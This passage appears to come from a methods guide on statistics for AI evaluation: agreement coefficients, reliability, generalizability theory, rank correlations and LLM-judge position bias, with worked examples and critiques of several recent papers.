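Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance and negative for agreement worse than chance. If both runs give the same single label to every item, *p*ₑ is 1 and kappa is undefined.

Plain kappa weights all disagreements equally, so on a scale from 1 to 5, a disagreement between 1 and 2 counts as much as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. When the weights grow as the square of the distance between ratings, weighted kappa estimates an ICC. Evaluators can also calculate an ICC directly on the ratings, which Stanford AIMS Lab considers usually defensible when the scale has at least five roughly evenly spaced steps.

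Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's despite the name, works with any number of judges and tolerates missing labels. It is

Krippendorff's alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

To calculate Krippendorff's alpha, the evaluator chooses how to measure the distance between two answers. For unordered labels, any two different labels are a distance of 1 apart. For numerical ratings, the distance is usually the squared difference, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2. The choice can change alpha considerably, so two published values are comparable only if they use the same distance measure.

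### When one label is rare

Raw agreement is most misleading when one label is rare, as it often is in safety testing. Suppose two runs of a model each flag 10 of 1,000 prompts as dangerous, with no overlap. They disagree on 20 prompts and agree on the other 980, so raw agreement is 98%.

Kappa compares the observed agreement, here 98%, with the agreement expected by chance. Two runs that each flag 1% of prompts at random would agree on 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.02% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about −0.01. The runs agree slightly less often than they would by chance, and they flag completely different prompts as dangerous.

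Some researchers make the opposite complaint, that kappa can be low even when agreement is good. If the two runs each had ten flags and shared five of them, they would agree on 99% of prompts, but kappa would be only 0.49. Two runs that each flagged half the prompts and also agreed on 99% would have a kappa of 0.98. Kappa is also unstable when flags are rare. With ten flags per run, each additional shared flag raises kappa by about 0.10 but raw agreement by only 0.2 percentage points.

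The usual alternatives assume less agreement by chance. The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, sets chance agreement at 50% for two labels, so PABAK equals 2*p*ₒ − 1. Gwet's AC1 sets chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of items that receive the rarer label.

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) reported PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa because kappa is known to fall sharply when labels are skewed. For their benchmark, which tests whether model judges favor answers with citations, two people checked 200 pairs of answers that were supposed to be equivalent in content. Their raw agreement was 92%, PABAK was 0.84 and AC1 was 0.92. Kappa would have been only about 0.1 if every disagreement was between "equivalent" and some other label.

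The high values are reasonable for the purpose of showing that the pairs were equivalent, because both people called 183 of the 200 equivalent. But they agreed on only one of the other 17, so their labels are nearly useless for finding pairs that aren't equivalent, a failure that kappa reflects and AC1 doesn't.

For the two safety runs with no flags in common, PABAK is 0.96 and AC1 is 0.98, so these coefficients can't replace kappa when the rare label is the one that matters. The safest solution is to report the four counts, which here are 0 prompts flagged by both runs, 10 flagged only by the first, 10 only by the second and 980 by neither. Readers can calculate any of the coefficients from these counts.

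### Averaging over more questions or runs

Longer tests are more reliable, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *K* times as long has reliability

K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

A benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 at 50 questions should reach 0.89 at 100 and 0.94 at 200. The simulated benchmark mentioned earlier has a reliability of 0.09 per answer, which gives 0.91 for 100 questions.

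Solving for *K* gives the length needed to reach a target *t*:

K = t × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − t))

Raising reliability from 0.80 to 0.95 takes 4.75 times as many questions, or about 238 instead of 50. The formula assumes that the new questions are as good as the old ones and that their errors are independent.

The same applies to averaging over repeated runs. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) tested how consistently models classify a caller's engagement, emotions and intentions. Three models that accept audio (GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rated 552 segments from 15 customer service calls on 213 measures. Each model processed every segment four times at a temperature of 0.3, with caching turned off. In this study, the segments vary and each model is the measuring instrument.

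Only 31 of the 213 measures had a single-run ICC of at least 0.90 in all three models. Averaging the four runs raised the number to 89. For individual models, it rose from 88 to 159 for GPT-4o audio, from 46 to 98 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 126 to 156 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reliability also depended on the kind of measure. With single runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.90 on all 15 measures of whether a speaker's words fitted the conversation, but on only 4 of 64 measures of emotion.

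Averaging should produce an increase like this. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a measure needs a single-run ICC of only 0.69 for the average of four runs to reach 0.90. Researchers who analyze recordings afterward and can do four runs should use the averaged figure. For a system that changes its behavior during a call based on one run, the single-run ICC has to meet the standard.

Even the reliable measures often gave different values in different models. For numerical measures, Krzemińska and colleagues called agreement near-ideal if two models differed on average by no more than 5% of the measure's range. For yes-or-no measures, they used kappa. Nine of the 31 measures that passed with single runs had near-ideal agreement in all three pairs of models, as did 19 of the 89 that passed after averaging. A company that switched models could therefore find that a perfectly repeatable engagement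 score had changed for every caller.

The formula that Krzemińska and colleagues print for ICC(3,1) is the one-way form, which treats drift between runs as noise. This probably makes little difference here, because nothing obvious would make identical reruns drift. They also reject Cronbach's alpha because they say it would overstate reliability. But if the four runs are treated as questions, alpha is algebraically identical to the standard averaged ICC, ICC(3,k), so it overstates reliability only if ICC(3,k) does too.

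The spread of the data affects the ICC in this study too. If few of the 15 callers were angry, real anger would vary little between callers, and the ICC for anger could be low even if the model's errors were small.

### Splitting the variance into its sources

The equation X = T + E puts every kind of error into one term. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits that term by source. Suppose several models answer the same questions and several judges grade every answer. Each grade is then the overall average plus a contribution from each of these sources:

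| Source | Example | Error when comparing models? | Error when estimating a level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One model is better than the others | No, this is what the test measures | No |
| Question | One question is harder for every model | No | Yes |
| Judge | One judge is more lenient | No | Yes |
| Model × question | One model has memorized a particular answer | Yes | Yes |
| Model × judge | One judge likes a particular model's style | Yes | Yes |
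| Question × judge | One judge is strict about medical questions | No | Yes |
| Remainder | Combinations of all three, and random noise | Yes | Yes |

The multiplication signs stand for interactions, which are effects that appear only in particular combinations. Differences between questions or judges cancel out when comparing models if every model is tested on the same questions with the same judges, but they still affect claims about a model's level. The ICC for consistency and the ICC for absolute agreement differ in the same way.

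Whether the choice of questions creates error also depends on the claim. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the specific questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider set of questions they represent. The choice of questions creates error only for generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions.

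An evaluator needs repeated trials to separate an interaction from random noise. Suppose a weak model answers one very hard question correctly. It may have memorized the answer, which would be a model × question interaction, or it may have been lucky. If the evaluator asks the question ten times, a model that has memorized the answer will get it right nearly every time, and one that was lucky usually won't.

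An evaluator who wants only the reliability of the benchmark as it was run can leave the two sources of error combined. The distinction matters for deciding whether to add questions or repeats, and for any claim about consistency. NIST gives an example from 22 frontier models that averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks. One task used word problems about small tables, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each individual question more consistently on the table problems, but their accuracy varied more from question to question, and the averages did not show this difference.

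Caching is a risk here too. When Anand first collected three grades per answer, the service returned a cached response in 99.8% of cases, which made the noise appear to be zero. Anand found this from the response identifiers in the log.

The choice of judge can be the largest source of uncertainty in safety ratings. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three model judges rate 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and measured the sources of uncertainty in the average rating. Differences between judges contributed 43.8% of the variance, and item × judge interactions contributed another 16.7%. The wording of the judging prompt had almost no effect by itself, but its interaction with the judge contributed 12.4%.

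Three judges are too few to estimate such shares precisely, but the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% whichever judge Messing left out. These figures are about the average rating, so they matter for claims about how safe responses are. A lenient judge would affect a ranking of models much less if it was equally lenient to all of them.

### Choosing the numbers of questions, judges and repeats

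With the separate variances in hand, an evaluator can predict the reliability of a design before paying for it. For comparing models with *Q* questions, *J* judges and *R* repeats, the error variance is

Var(model × question)/Q + Var(model × judge)/J + Var(model × question × judge)/(Q × J) + Var(noise)/(Q × J × R)

and the reliability, called the generalizability coefficient, is Var(model) divided by the sum of Var(model) and this error.

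Take a hypothetical benchmark on which these variances are 40, 1, 20 and 40, in the order of the formula, and Var(model) is 4:

| Questions | Judges | Repeats | Grades per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 300 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 300 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 300 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.78 |

For the same total of 300 grades, adding two judges raises reliability much more than adding questions or repeats. It even raises reliability more than using a thousand questions with one judge, because adding questions doesn't reduce the model × judge variance. That variance limits reliability with one judge to 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't account for this limit because it assumes that errors are unrelated across questions, while a judge who favors one model's style makes related errors on every question.

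Anand measured this limit on real benchmarks. With all nine judges as the population, the limit for a single judge on MT-Bench was 0.60, and reaching 0.80 with 30 questions would have taken 25 judges. Three of the nine were unusual choices, including a deliberately weak model. Without them, the limit rose to 0.80, and five judges were enough. The coefficient therefore depends on the population of judges as well as the population of models.

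The method of grading made an even larger difference. In a smaller experiment with 11 systems, judges picked the better of two answers, and the limit for a single judge was 0.99. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the evaluator has to show each pair in both orders.

The best design varies between benchmarks. Messing also studied MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that has an answer key and so needs no judges. There, differences between questions contributed about 80% of the variance in estimated accuracy. With the same number of calls, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design based on the measured variances, which added new questions first and then varied the prompts. On the safety ratings, using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many calls as a single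 judge and prompt. Using five prompts and eight repeats with the same three judges took 120 times as many calls as a single judge and prompt, and gained only another 5%.

Repeats are therefore usually a poor way to make a benchmark average more precise. But they are the only way to measure consistency, and the evaluator needs some to use the formula. Messing recommends a small pilot study that varies everything likely to vary in use, then a larger study designed from the pilot's results.

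The pilot must also separate the variances that the formula needs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, uses generalizability theory because a single ICC can't show whether an audit needs more repeats or more models. But the variances it reports come from a simplified analysis that can't separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt, because it treats each combination of the two as one unit.

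It isn't clear in general whether model judges or people are more reliable. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability*, a 2025 study of student essays, found higher coefficients for human raters than for AI raters with the same numbers of tasks and raters. Anand found the reverse on a set of news summaries, where the model × judge variance, relative to the real differences between systems, was 0.07 to 0.13 for model judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. Both results may well be right, because one study compared students and the other compared summarization systems.

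Adding judges also improves reliability more than it improves agreement with experts. On the same summaries, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation with the experts' ordering of the systems (Kendall's tau) rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### Converting reliability into points

The *standard error of measurement* expresses unreliability in the units of the test:

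standard error of measurement = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

If models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the reliability is 0.90, the standard error is 1.58 points, and a 95% interval around one model's score extends about 3.1 points either way. The difference between two models contains the errors of both, so its standard error is √2 times as large. Two models must be about 4.4 points apart for the difference to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

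The choice of models affects the standard error much less than it affects the coefficient. In the two drift examples, the ICC for absolute agreement was 0.98 for the widely spaced models and 0.29 for the close ones. The total variances were 170.7 and 5.67, which give standard deviations of 13.1 and 2.4 points. The standard error is exactly 2 points in both cases, the size of the drift.

For this reason Anand prefers to report the smallest detectable difference between two systems, which is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). With 30 MT-Bench questions and one judge, this difference was 0.63 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand also collected 17 improvements that other papers had reported on MT-Bench. After conversion to the same scale, their median was 0.17 points, and all 17 were too small to detect, even with the full 80 questions.

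The improvements may still be real. Anand used a generic grading scale and a panel that included weak judges, and MT-Bench's own instructions reduced the detectable difference to 0.56 points. The calculation also treats the judge as one drawn from a population of judges. A paper that claims only that one particular judge gives its model a higher score doesn't have to count disagreement between judges as error, but most readers will take a higher MT-Bench score to mean that the model is better.

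## Calculating agreement between rankings

Many evaluations end in a ranking, and often the order of the models is all that readers take from them. Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau and Kendall's W measure how well rankings agree, whether the rankings come from different tests, judges or reruns. Suppose three judges each rank five models, with 1 as the best rank:

| Model | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Sum of ranks |
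|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks instead of scores. For two rankings of *n* models without ties, it simplifies to

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Judges 1 and 3 agree on model A and differ by one place on the other four, so the squared differences add up to 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.90 for judges 1 and 2, and 0.60 for judges 2 and 3.

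Kendall's tau counts pairs of models. A pair is concordant if both judges put the same model ahead, and discordant if they don't:

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Five models make ten pairs. Judges 1 and 3 agree on the order of eight pairs and disagree on two (B–C and D–E), so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. Rho and tau are both 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, but they usually differ in between, as they do here, where rho is 0.80.

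Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.60 means 80% of pairs. In *Quantifying Divergence in Inter-LLM Communication Through API Retrieval and Ranking*, Al-Masri (2026) asked five models to list and rank ten web services for each of 15 tasks. The paper interprets tau values above 0.60 as meaning that over 60% of pairs were in the same order, when they mean over 80%. Tau also requires both rankings to contain the same items. In this study, the average Jaccard index between the models' lists was 0.36, so two lists of ten typically shared only about five services, and tau can't be calculated for the full lists without a rule for services that appear in only one.

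Kendall's W summarizes any number of rankings at once. If the three judges agreed perfectly, the sums of ranks would be 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, which is as far apart as they can be. If the judges' differences canceled out completely, every sum would be 9. W is the actual spread of the sums divided by the largest possible spread. For *m* rankings of *n* models,

W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank sum and the average rank sum. Here S is 25 + 9 + 1 + 16 + 25 = 76, and perfect agreement would give 90, so W is 76/90 = 0.84.

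W is closely related to the average rho over all pairs of judges. Every ranking of the same models without ties has the same variance, V. The variance of the rank sums is therefore *m*V plus *m*(*m* − 1)V times the average rho, and under perfect agreement it is *m*²V. Dividing the first by the second and rearranging gives

average rho = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

In the example, this is (3 × 0.844 − 1)/2 = 0.77, which is also the average of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60.

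### Random rankings and the value of W

Random rankings give a W of about 1/*m*, although researchers often describe a W of 0 as random agreement. Al-Masri calls a W of 0 "complete independence of rankings", and *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) describes it as judges agreeing no more than chance would predict.

Rho averages 0 over random rankings. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) proves this by symmetry. Every ranking is as likely as its reverse, which has the opposite rho, so the two cancel. Setting the average rho to 0 in the formula above gives *m*W − 1 = 0, or W = 1/*m*. Random rankings therefore have an average W of 0.50 with two judges, 0.25 with four and 0.125 with eight.

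*How should we aggregate ratings?* (2024) notes that W is 0 when all the rank sums are equal. With two judges, this happens only if one ranking is the reverse of the other. With more judges, the average rho is then −1/(*m* − 1), so the judges disagree more than they would by chance.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, points out that the same W corresponds to a different average rho depending on the number of rankings. For example, a W of 0.51 corresponds to an average rho of 0.35 with four rankings but only 0.02 with two. The paper also cites a study by Trhlik and colleagues that ranked nine models in five contexts and found W between 0.36 and 0.90, depending on the trait. With five rankings, a W of 0.36 corresponds to an average rho of 0.20, although the W may look like moderate agreement.

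The surest way to judge whether a W could be due to chance is to simulate random rankings. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* reports a W of 0.921 for six rankings of six items and compares it with a million sets of random rankings, so its conclusion that the agreement isn't due to chance doesn't depend on how it describes W = 0. It also warns that a high W doesn't show that the judges agree about anything interesting. For example, judges who all ranked answers by length would have a W of 1.

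### What ranks discard

One advantage of ranks over scores is that they don't require equal steps on a scale to mean equal differences, so the gap between grades of 4 and 5 needn't be as large as the gap between 1 and 2. As *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (2011) explains, a rank correlation also doesn't depend on a linear relationship between the two sets of scores. Ranks remove the effect of a judge's habit of scoring high or low, and they prevent one extreme score from dominating the result. The ICC for consistency is also unaffected when a judge adds the same number of points to every score, but ranks are unaffected by any change that preserves the order.

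The disadvantage is that ranks ignore some important changes. In the first example below, six models' failure rates are ten times as high on a second test, but their ranks stay the same. In the second, the models' order changes completely even though their rates barely move.

| Model | Example 1, first test | Example 1, second test | Example 2, first test | Example 2, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
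| A | 0.2% | 2% | 1.00% | 1.05% |
| B | 0.4% | 4% | 1.01% | 1.04% |
| C | 0.7% | 7% | 1.02% | 1.03% |
| D | 1.1% | 11% | 1.03% | 1.02% |
| E | 1.6% | 16% | 1.04% | 1.01% |
| F | 2.5% | 25% | 1.05% | 1.00% |

In the first example, rho, tau and W are all 1, even though three models fail less than 1% of the time on the first test and none does on the second. The ordinary correlation between the scores is also 1, because the second set of scores is an exact multiple of the first. The ICC for absolute agreement, which takes changes in level into account, is only 0.09.

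In the second example, rho and tau are −1 and W is 0, the worst possible values, although no model's failure rate differs by more than 0.05 percentage points between the two tests. All six models fail about 1% of the time on both tests, so for most purposes the tests agree. The order of the models would probably be noise, since it would take about 310,000 prompts per model to distinguish even the largest gap, between 1.00% and 1.05%, from zero.

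Scores can change a lot in real data too while the order remains fairly stable. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models short scenarios with two defensible choices and recorded how often each model chose the more secular or more emancipative option. Each scenario put the model in one of four roles. On average, the models chose that option 57% of the time when acting as an agent and 80% of the time when judging someone else's behavior. The models' rankings still agreed more than random rankings would for every factor the researchers tested (role, topic, language and temperature).

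The rankings agreed most at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role, but some models in the middle moved by nine places or more. One of them, T-lite, was 19th in one role and 4th in another on the same scale. A single coefficient for the whole ranking is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular model's position is stable.

### Ties

Ties are common in safety testing because several models may have no failures. Tied models are usually given the average of the places they occupy, so two models tied for first each get a rank of 1.5. Rho is best calculated as the ordinary correlation of these ranks, because the shortcut formula is exact only without ties.

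Tau and W need corrections, or they understate agreement. Suppose two tests both give four models the ranks 1.5, 1.5, 3 and 4. The rankings are identical, but the basic formulas give a tau of 0.83 and a W of 0.90. A corrected version, tau-b, replaces the number of pairs with

√((pairs not tied on the first test) × (pairs not tied on the second test))

One of the six pairs is tied on both tests, so tau-b is 5/√(5 × 5) = 1. For W, the correction subtracts *m* times the sum of (t³ − t) from the denominator, where *t* is the number of models in a tied group and the sum covers every tied group in every ranking. Here that lowers the denominator from 240 to 216 and raises W to 1. If all the models tie on every test, the corrected coefficients are undefined because there is no order to compare.

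Evaluators shouldn't break ties by an arbitrary rule such as alphabetical order. If four models have no failures on either of two tests, sorting them alphabetically both times makes the tests appear to agree on their order, even though the models tied on both.

### Small numbers of models

With few models, even perfect agreement can occur by chance. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways. One of these matches a given ranking exactly and another reverses it, so a perfect rho has a two-sided exact p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. In *A new measure of rank correlation*, Kendall (1938) used the same approach for tau, comparing one ranking with all possible rankings.

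If two neighboring models in a ranking of five swap places, rho falls to 0.90 and the p-value rises to 0.083, above the usual 0.05 threshold. With four models, even a perfect rho has a p-value of 0.083, so no result can fall below the threshold.

Approximate p-values are unreliable with so few models. For a perfect rho with five models, the large-sample formula in *The 3rd International Planning Competition* gives 0.046, and another common approximation, based on the t distribution, gives 0. Exact values are easy to calculate for small groups, so there is little reason to use either approximation.

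A low p-value also shows only that the order isn't random, which is a weak claim if some models are obviously better than others. Suppose a test reliably separates five strong models from five weak ones, but ranks the models within each group at random. Rho between two runs of this test would average 0.76, although the test is useless for choosing among the strong models. As with the ICC, an evaluator who wants to compare the leading models should calculate the coefficient for those models alone.

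### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval shows how much a coefficient might vary with different data. The evaluator draws a sample from the data with replacement, recalculates the coefficient, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling questions shows how much the agreement depends on the particular questions, and resampling models shows how much it depends on the particular models. Resampling models fails badly when there are few of them. If five models have a rho of 1, every resample that contains at least two different models also has a rho of 1. The interval therefore runs from 1 to 1, which suggests complete certainty even though the sample has only five models.

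Didenko and colleagues resampled scenarios 2,000 times, but for two of their results, the resulting interval didn't include the reported W. This is probably because a resample repeats some scenarios and omits others, which adds noise to the rankings and so tends to lower W.

Didenko and colleagues gave each role its own scenarios, 28 for each of the two value scales, so the rankings would have differed somewhat between roles even if roles had no effect. To find the highest W they could expect, they shuffled scenarios between roles and recalculated the rankings 800 times. Comparing the observed W with this maximum is fairer than comparing it with 1.

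Their intervals don't cover changes in prompt wording, which the study didn't vary. They cite work by Mizrahi and colleagues in which, for 15 of 25 benchmark tasks, at least one pair of paraphrased prompts produced roughly opposite rankings of the models, with a negative correlation.

### Rankings between models and within a model

The rankings so far compare models with one another, but a researcher can also rank one model's scores, for example to see whether it scores higher for honesty than for kindness on two different tests. Either kind of agreement can occur without the other. Suppose three models score 80, 70 and 60 for honesty and 50, 40 and 30 for kindness on one test. On a second test, every honesty score is 60 points lower and the kindness scores are unchanged. The order of the models is the same for both values, so rho between models is 1. But every model now scores higher for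 kindness than for honesty, so the ranking within each model has reversed.

Didenko and colleagues cite a result of the second kind from a study called *STONIC*, which compared how models ranked their own values on a questionnaire with how they ranked them when completing descriptions of situations. Over 14 comparisons, the median rho within a model was 0.04. A stable ranking of models on one value would not show whether each model ranks its own values consistently.

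Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) use both kinds of ranking in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* They measure *knowledge-aware refusal*, which is whether a model declines the factual questions it would otherwise get wrong. Their Refusal Index is the rho, within one model and over many questions, between the model's probability of refusing and its probability of giving a wrong answer. A single answer doesn't reveal either probability, so they ask every question once with refusal allowed, ask the refused questions again with an answer required, and estimate rho from the counts. The estimate assumes that the two probabilities are related in the same way as two normally distributed variables.

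Because the index uses only ranks, it doesn't show whether a model refuses often enough. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 refused 6% of questions and answered 34% correctly, so it got about 60% wrong. Its index was 0.28. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85%, answered 9% correctly and had an index of 0.52. Pan and colleagues consider it an advantage that the index doesn't depend on how often a model refuses, because a prompt can easily change that. But a model could have a perfect index and refuse almost nothing, if its small chance of refusing rose with its chance of being wrong.

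They then used W to test whether the index ranks 16 models in the same order across eight settings, consisting of four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees and four benchmarks for false statements. W was 0.87 for the share of correct answers but only 0.47 for the Refusal Index. Pan and colleagues argue that the other measures' rankings are stable mostly because of differences in accuracy and refusal rate. When they statistically removed the effects of both, W was 0.49 for the index and between 0.30 and 0.39 for the other measures.

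This evidence is weaker than it looks. The study gives 0.25 as the W of random rankings, which is correct for four rankings, but for eight it would be 0.125. The index's W of 0.47 corresponds to an average rho of 0.29 with four rankings and 0.39 with eight, which is modest agreement either way. The adjustment also seems imperfect. After the researchers removed the effect of the share of correct answers, that share itself should have had no differences left to rank, but its W was still 0.39. The adjustment may therefore also have produced some of the index's 0.49.

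### How individual items affect a ranking

Rankings often come from total scores, so they depend on the items that make up the total. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five language models as judges of scientific papers. The models answered a yes-or-no checklist about how well each paper reports its statistical methods, and a paper's score was its number of "yes" answers. The researchers compared the models' rankings with rankings from human experts' answers, for three sets of 32 to 38 papers.

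With all items included, rho between a model's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.36 to 0.72. When the items were divided by how well models and humans had agreed on them, rho was about 0.58 to 0.93 for the high-agreement items, 0.47 to 0.76 for the middle group, and sometimes close to zero or negative for the low-agreement items.

Many of the disagreements came from ambiguous items. One item was whether a paper reported the size of each group for every statistical model tested. The language models often answered "yes" if the paper reported the sizes for only some of the statistical models, while the human experts required all. Van der Kuil and colleagues split this item in two, clarified or removed others, and applied the revised checklist to the same papers on post-traumatic stress. Cohen's kappa between model and human answers rose for all five language models. Rho rose for four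 of them, but GPT-5 mini's fell from 0.63 to 0.41 even though its kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.73.

On those papers, GPT-5 mini had the highest kappa of the five models and the lowest rho. With only 38 papers, the differences in rho could easily be due to chance, but the two results are compatible. If a judge wrongly answers "yes" to the same item for every paper, its kappa falls but the order of the papers stays the same. A judge with fewer errors can change the order more if its errors affect only some papers, especially when many papers have nearly equal scores.

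The finding about high-agreement items is partly guaranteed, because a model that answered every item as the experts did would produce the same ranking. High agreement also doesn't make an item useful for ranking. If every paper deserves a "yes" and gets one, agreement is perfect, but the item adds a point to every score and doesn't affect the ranking. Anyone automating part of a checklist should therefore choose the items on one set of papers, check that they distinguish between papers, and test the resulting ranking on another set.

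## Checking for answers that are consistently wrong

Repeats reveal only the errors that change from one repeat to the next. If a model judge always grades longer answers higher than they deserve, the bonus is the same on every reading, and a reliability coefficient counts it as a real difference between answers. The same happens with the memorized solutions in the hypothetical coding benchmark.

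To find a bias like this, an evaluator has to vary its cause and know what should happen to the verdict. This is easiest when a judge compares two answers, because swapping their order should never change which one wins.

### Swapping the order of two answers

Suppose a judge rates the content of answer A higher than that of answer B by an amount *d*, and adds a bonus *p* to whichever answer comes first. Ignoring noise:

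- with A first, the judge picks A if d + p > 0
- with B first, the judge picks A if d − p > 0

If *d* is larger than *p*, A wins in both orders. If *d* lies between −*p* and *p*, whichever answer comes first wins, so the two verdicts conflict. In both cases, reruns in a single order would give the same verdict every time. Over the two orders, the bonus helps A once and B once, so it averages out like random error.

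The *flip rate* is the share of pairs whose winner changes after the swap. In this simple model, a pair flips when the bonus outweighs the difference in content, so the same judge will flip more often on close pairs.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made pairs of answers as similar as they could by asking GPT-3.5 the same question twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of these pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Claude-v1 favored the first answer 75% of the time, but only 11% of the time after they renamed the two assistants, so most of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". Their remedy was to count a win only if an answer won in both orders, and to call everything else a tie.

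Those judges are long out of date. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine companies in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. It used three benchmarks of paired answers: MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons with human preferences), JudgeBench (350 pairs labeled for objective correctness) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer). All the judges ran at temperature 0, and the researchers suppressed or limited the reasoning of models that normally reason first, so the results may not hold when those models reason as usual.

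For 17 of the judges, they repeated each comparison three to five times with caching disabled. They measured test-retest reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, and position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons that the first answer won. These are four of the results on MT-Bench:

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Flip rate | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 |
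| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.038 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the 17 judges and also the highest position bias. This combination, which Norman and colleagues call the "consistency–bias paradox", isn't very surprising, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time a comparison was repeated. High reliability doesn't always come with high position bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as repeatable as Qwen 3 8B and rarely changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped.

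Minimax M2.7 had the lowest test-retest reliability, so someone who looked only at reruns would choose Qwen 3 8B over it by a wide margin. But the two models had nearly the same flip rate when the answers were swapped. Minimax M2.7's flips went in both directions about equally often, so its position bias was close to zero.

The position bias figures look too high. If there are no ties, a pair with the same winner in both orders gives one win to each position, so only flipped pairs can move the first answer's share of wins away from one half. Position bias therefore can't exceed half the flip rate, or about 0.095 for Qwen 3 8B. The study may have reported the whole gap between first-place and second-place wins, or counted ties as losses for the first answer. The flip rate is easier to interpret. Swapping the answers changed 19% of Qwen 3 8B's verdicts, while rerunning the same comparisons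 changed almost none.

The average flip rate also rose on harder material, from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 13% to 38%. Average test-retest reliability fell only from 0.944 to 0.913, so reruns gave little sign of the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, on only about 2% of pairs.

Showing answers in a fixed order can hide a judge's position bias. RewardBench's standard loading code for judges that write out their verdicts puts the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%. With this order, Cohen's kappa would be 0 for every judge because the correct label never varies. Norman and colleagues randomized the positions and got kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

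### Exact match, kappa and ties

Norman and colleagues also compared each judge's verdicts with the human labels, using both exact match (the share of verdicts that agree with the label) and kappa. On MT-Bench, exact match was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for all 21 judges. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they estimate at about one third because MT-Bench has three labels (A is better, B is better, or a tie). By their account, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

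With 85% agreement and chance agreement of one third, kappa is (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, not 0.48. For kappa to be 0.48, chance agreement would have to be 71%, which would require both the judge and the human raters to use one label most of the time. But the paper describes the labels as balanced. If both raters use the labels in the same proportions, balance gives the lowest possible chance agreement, so the paper is wrong to state that balance raises it.

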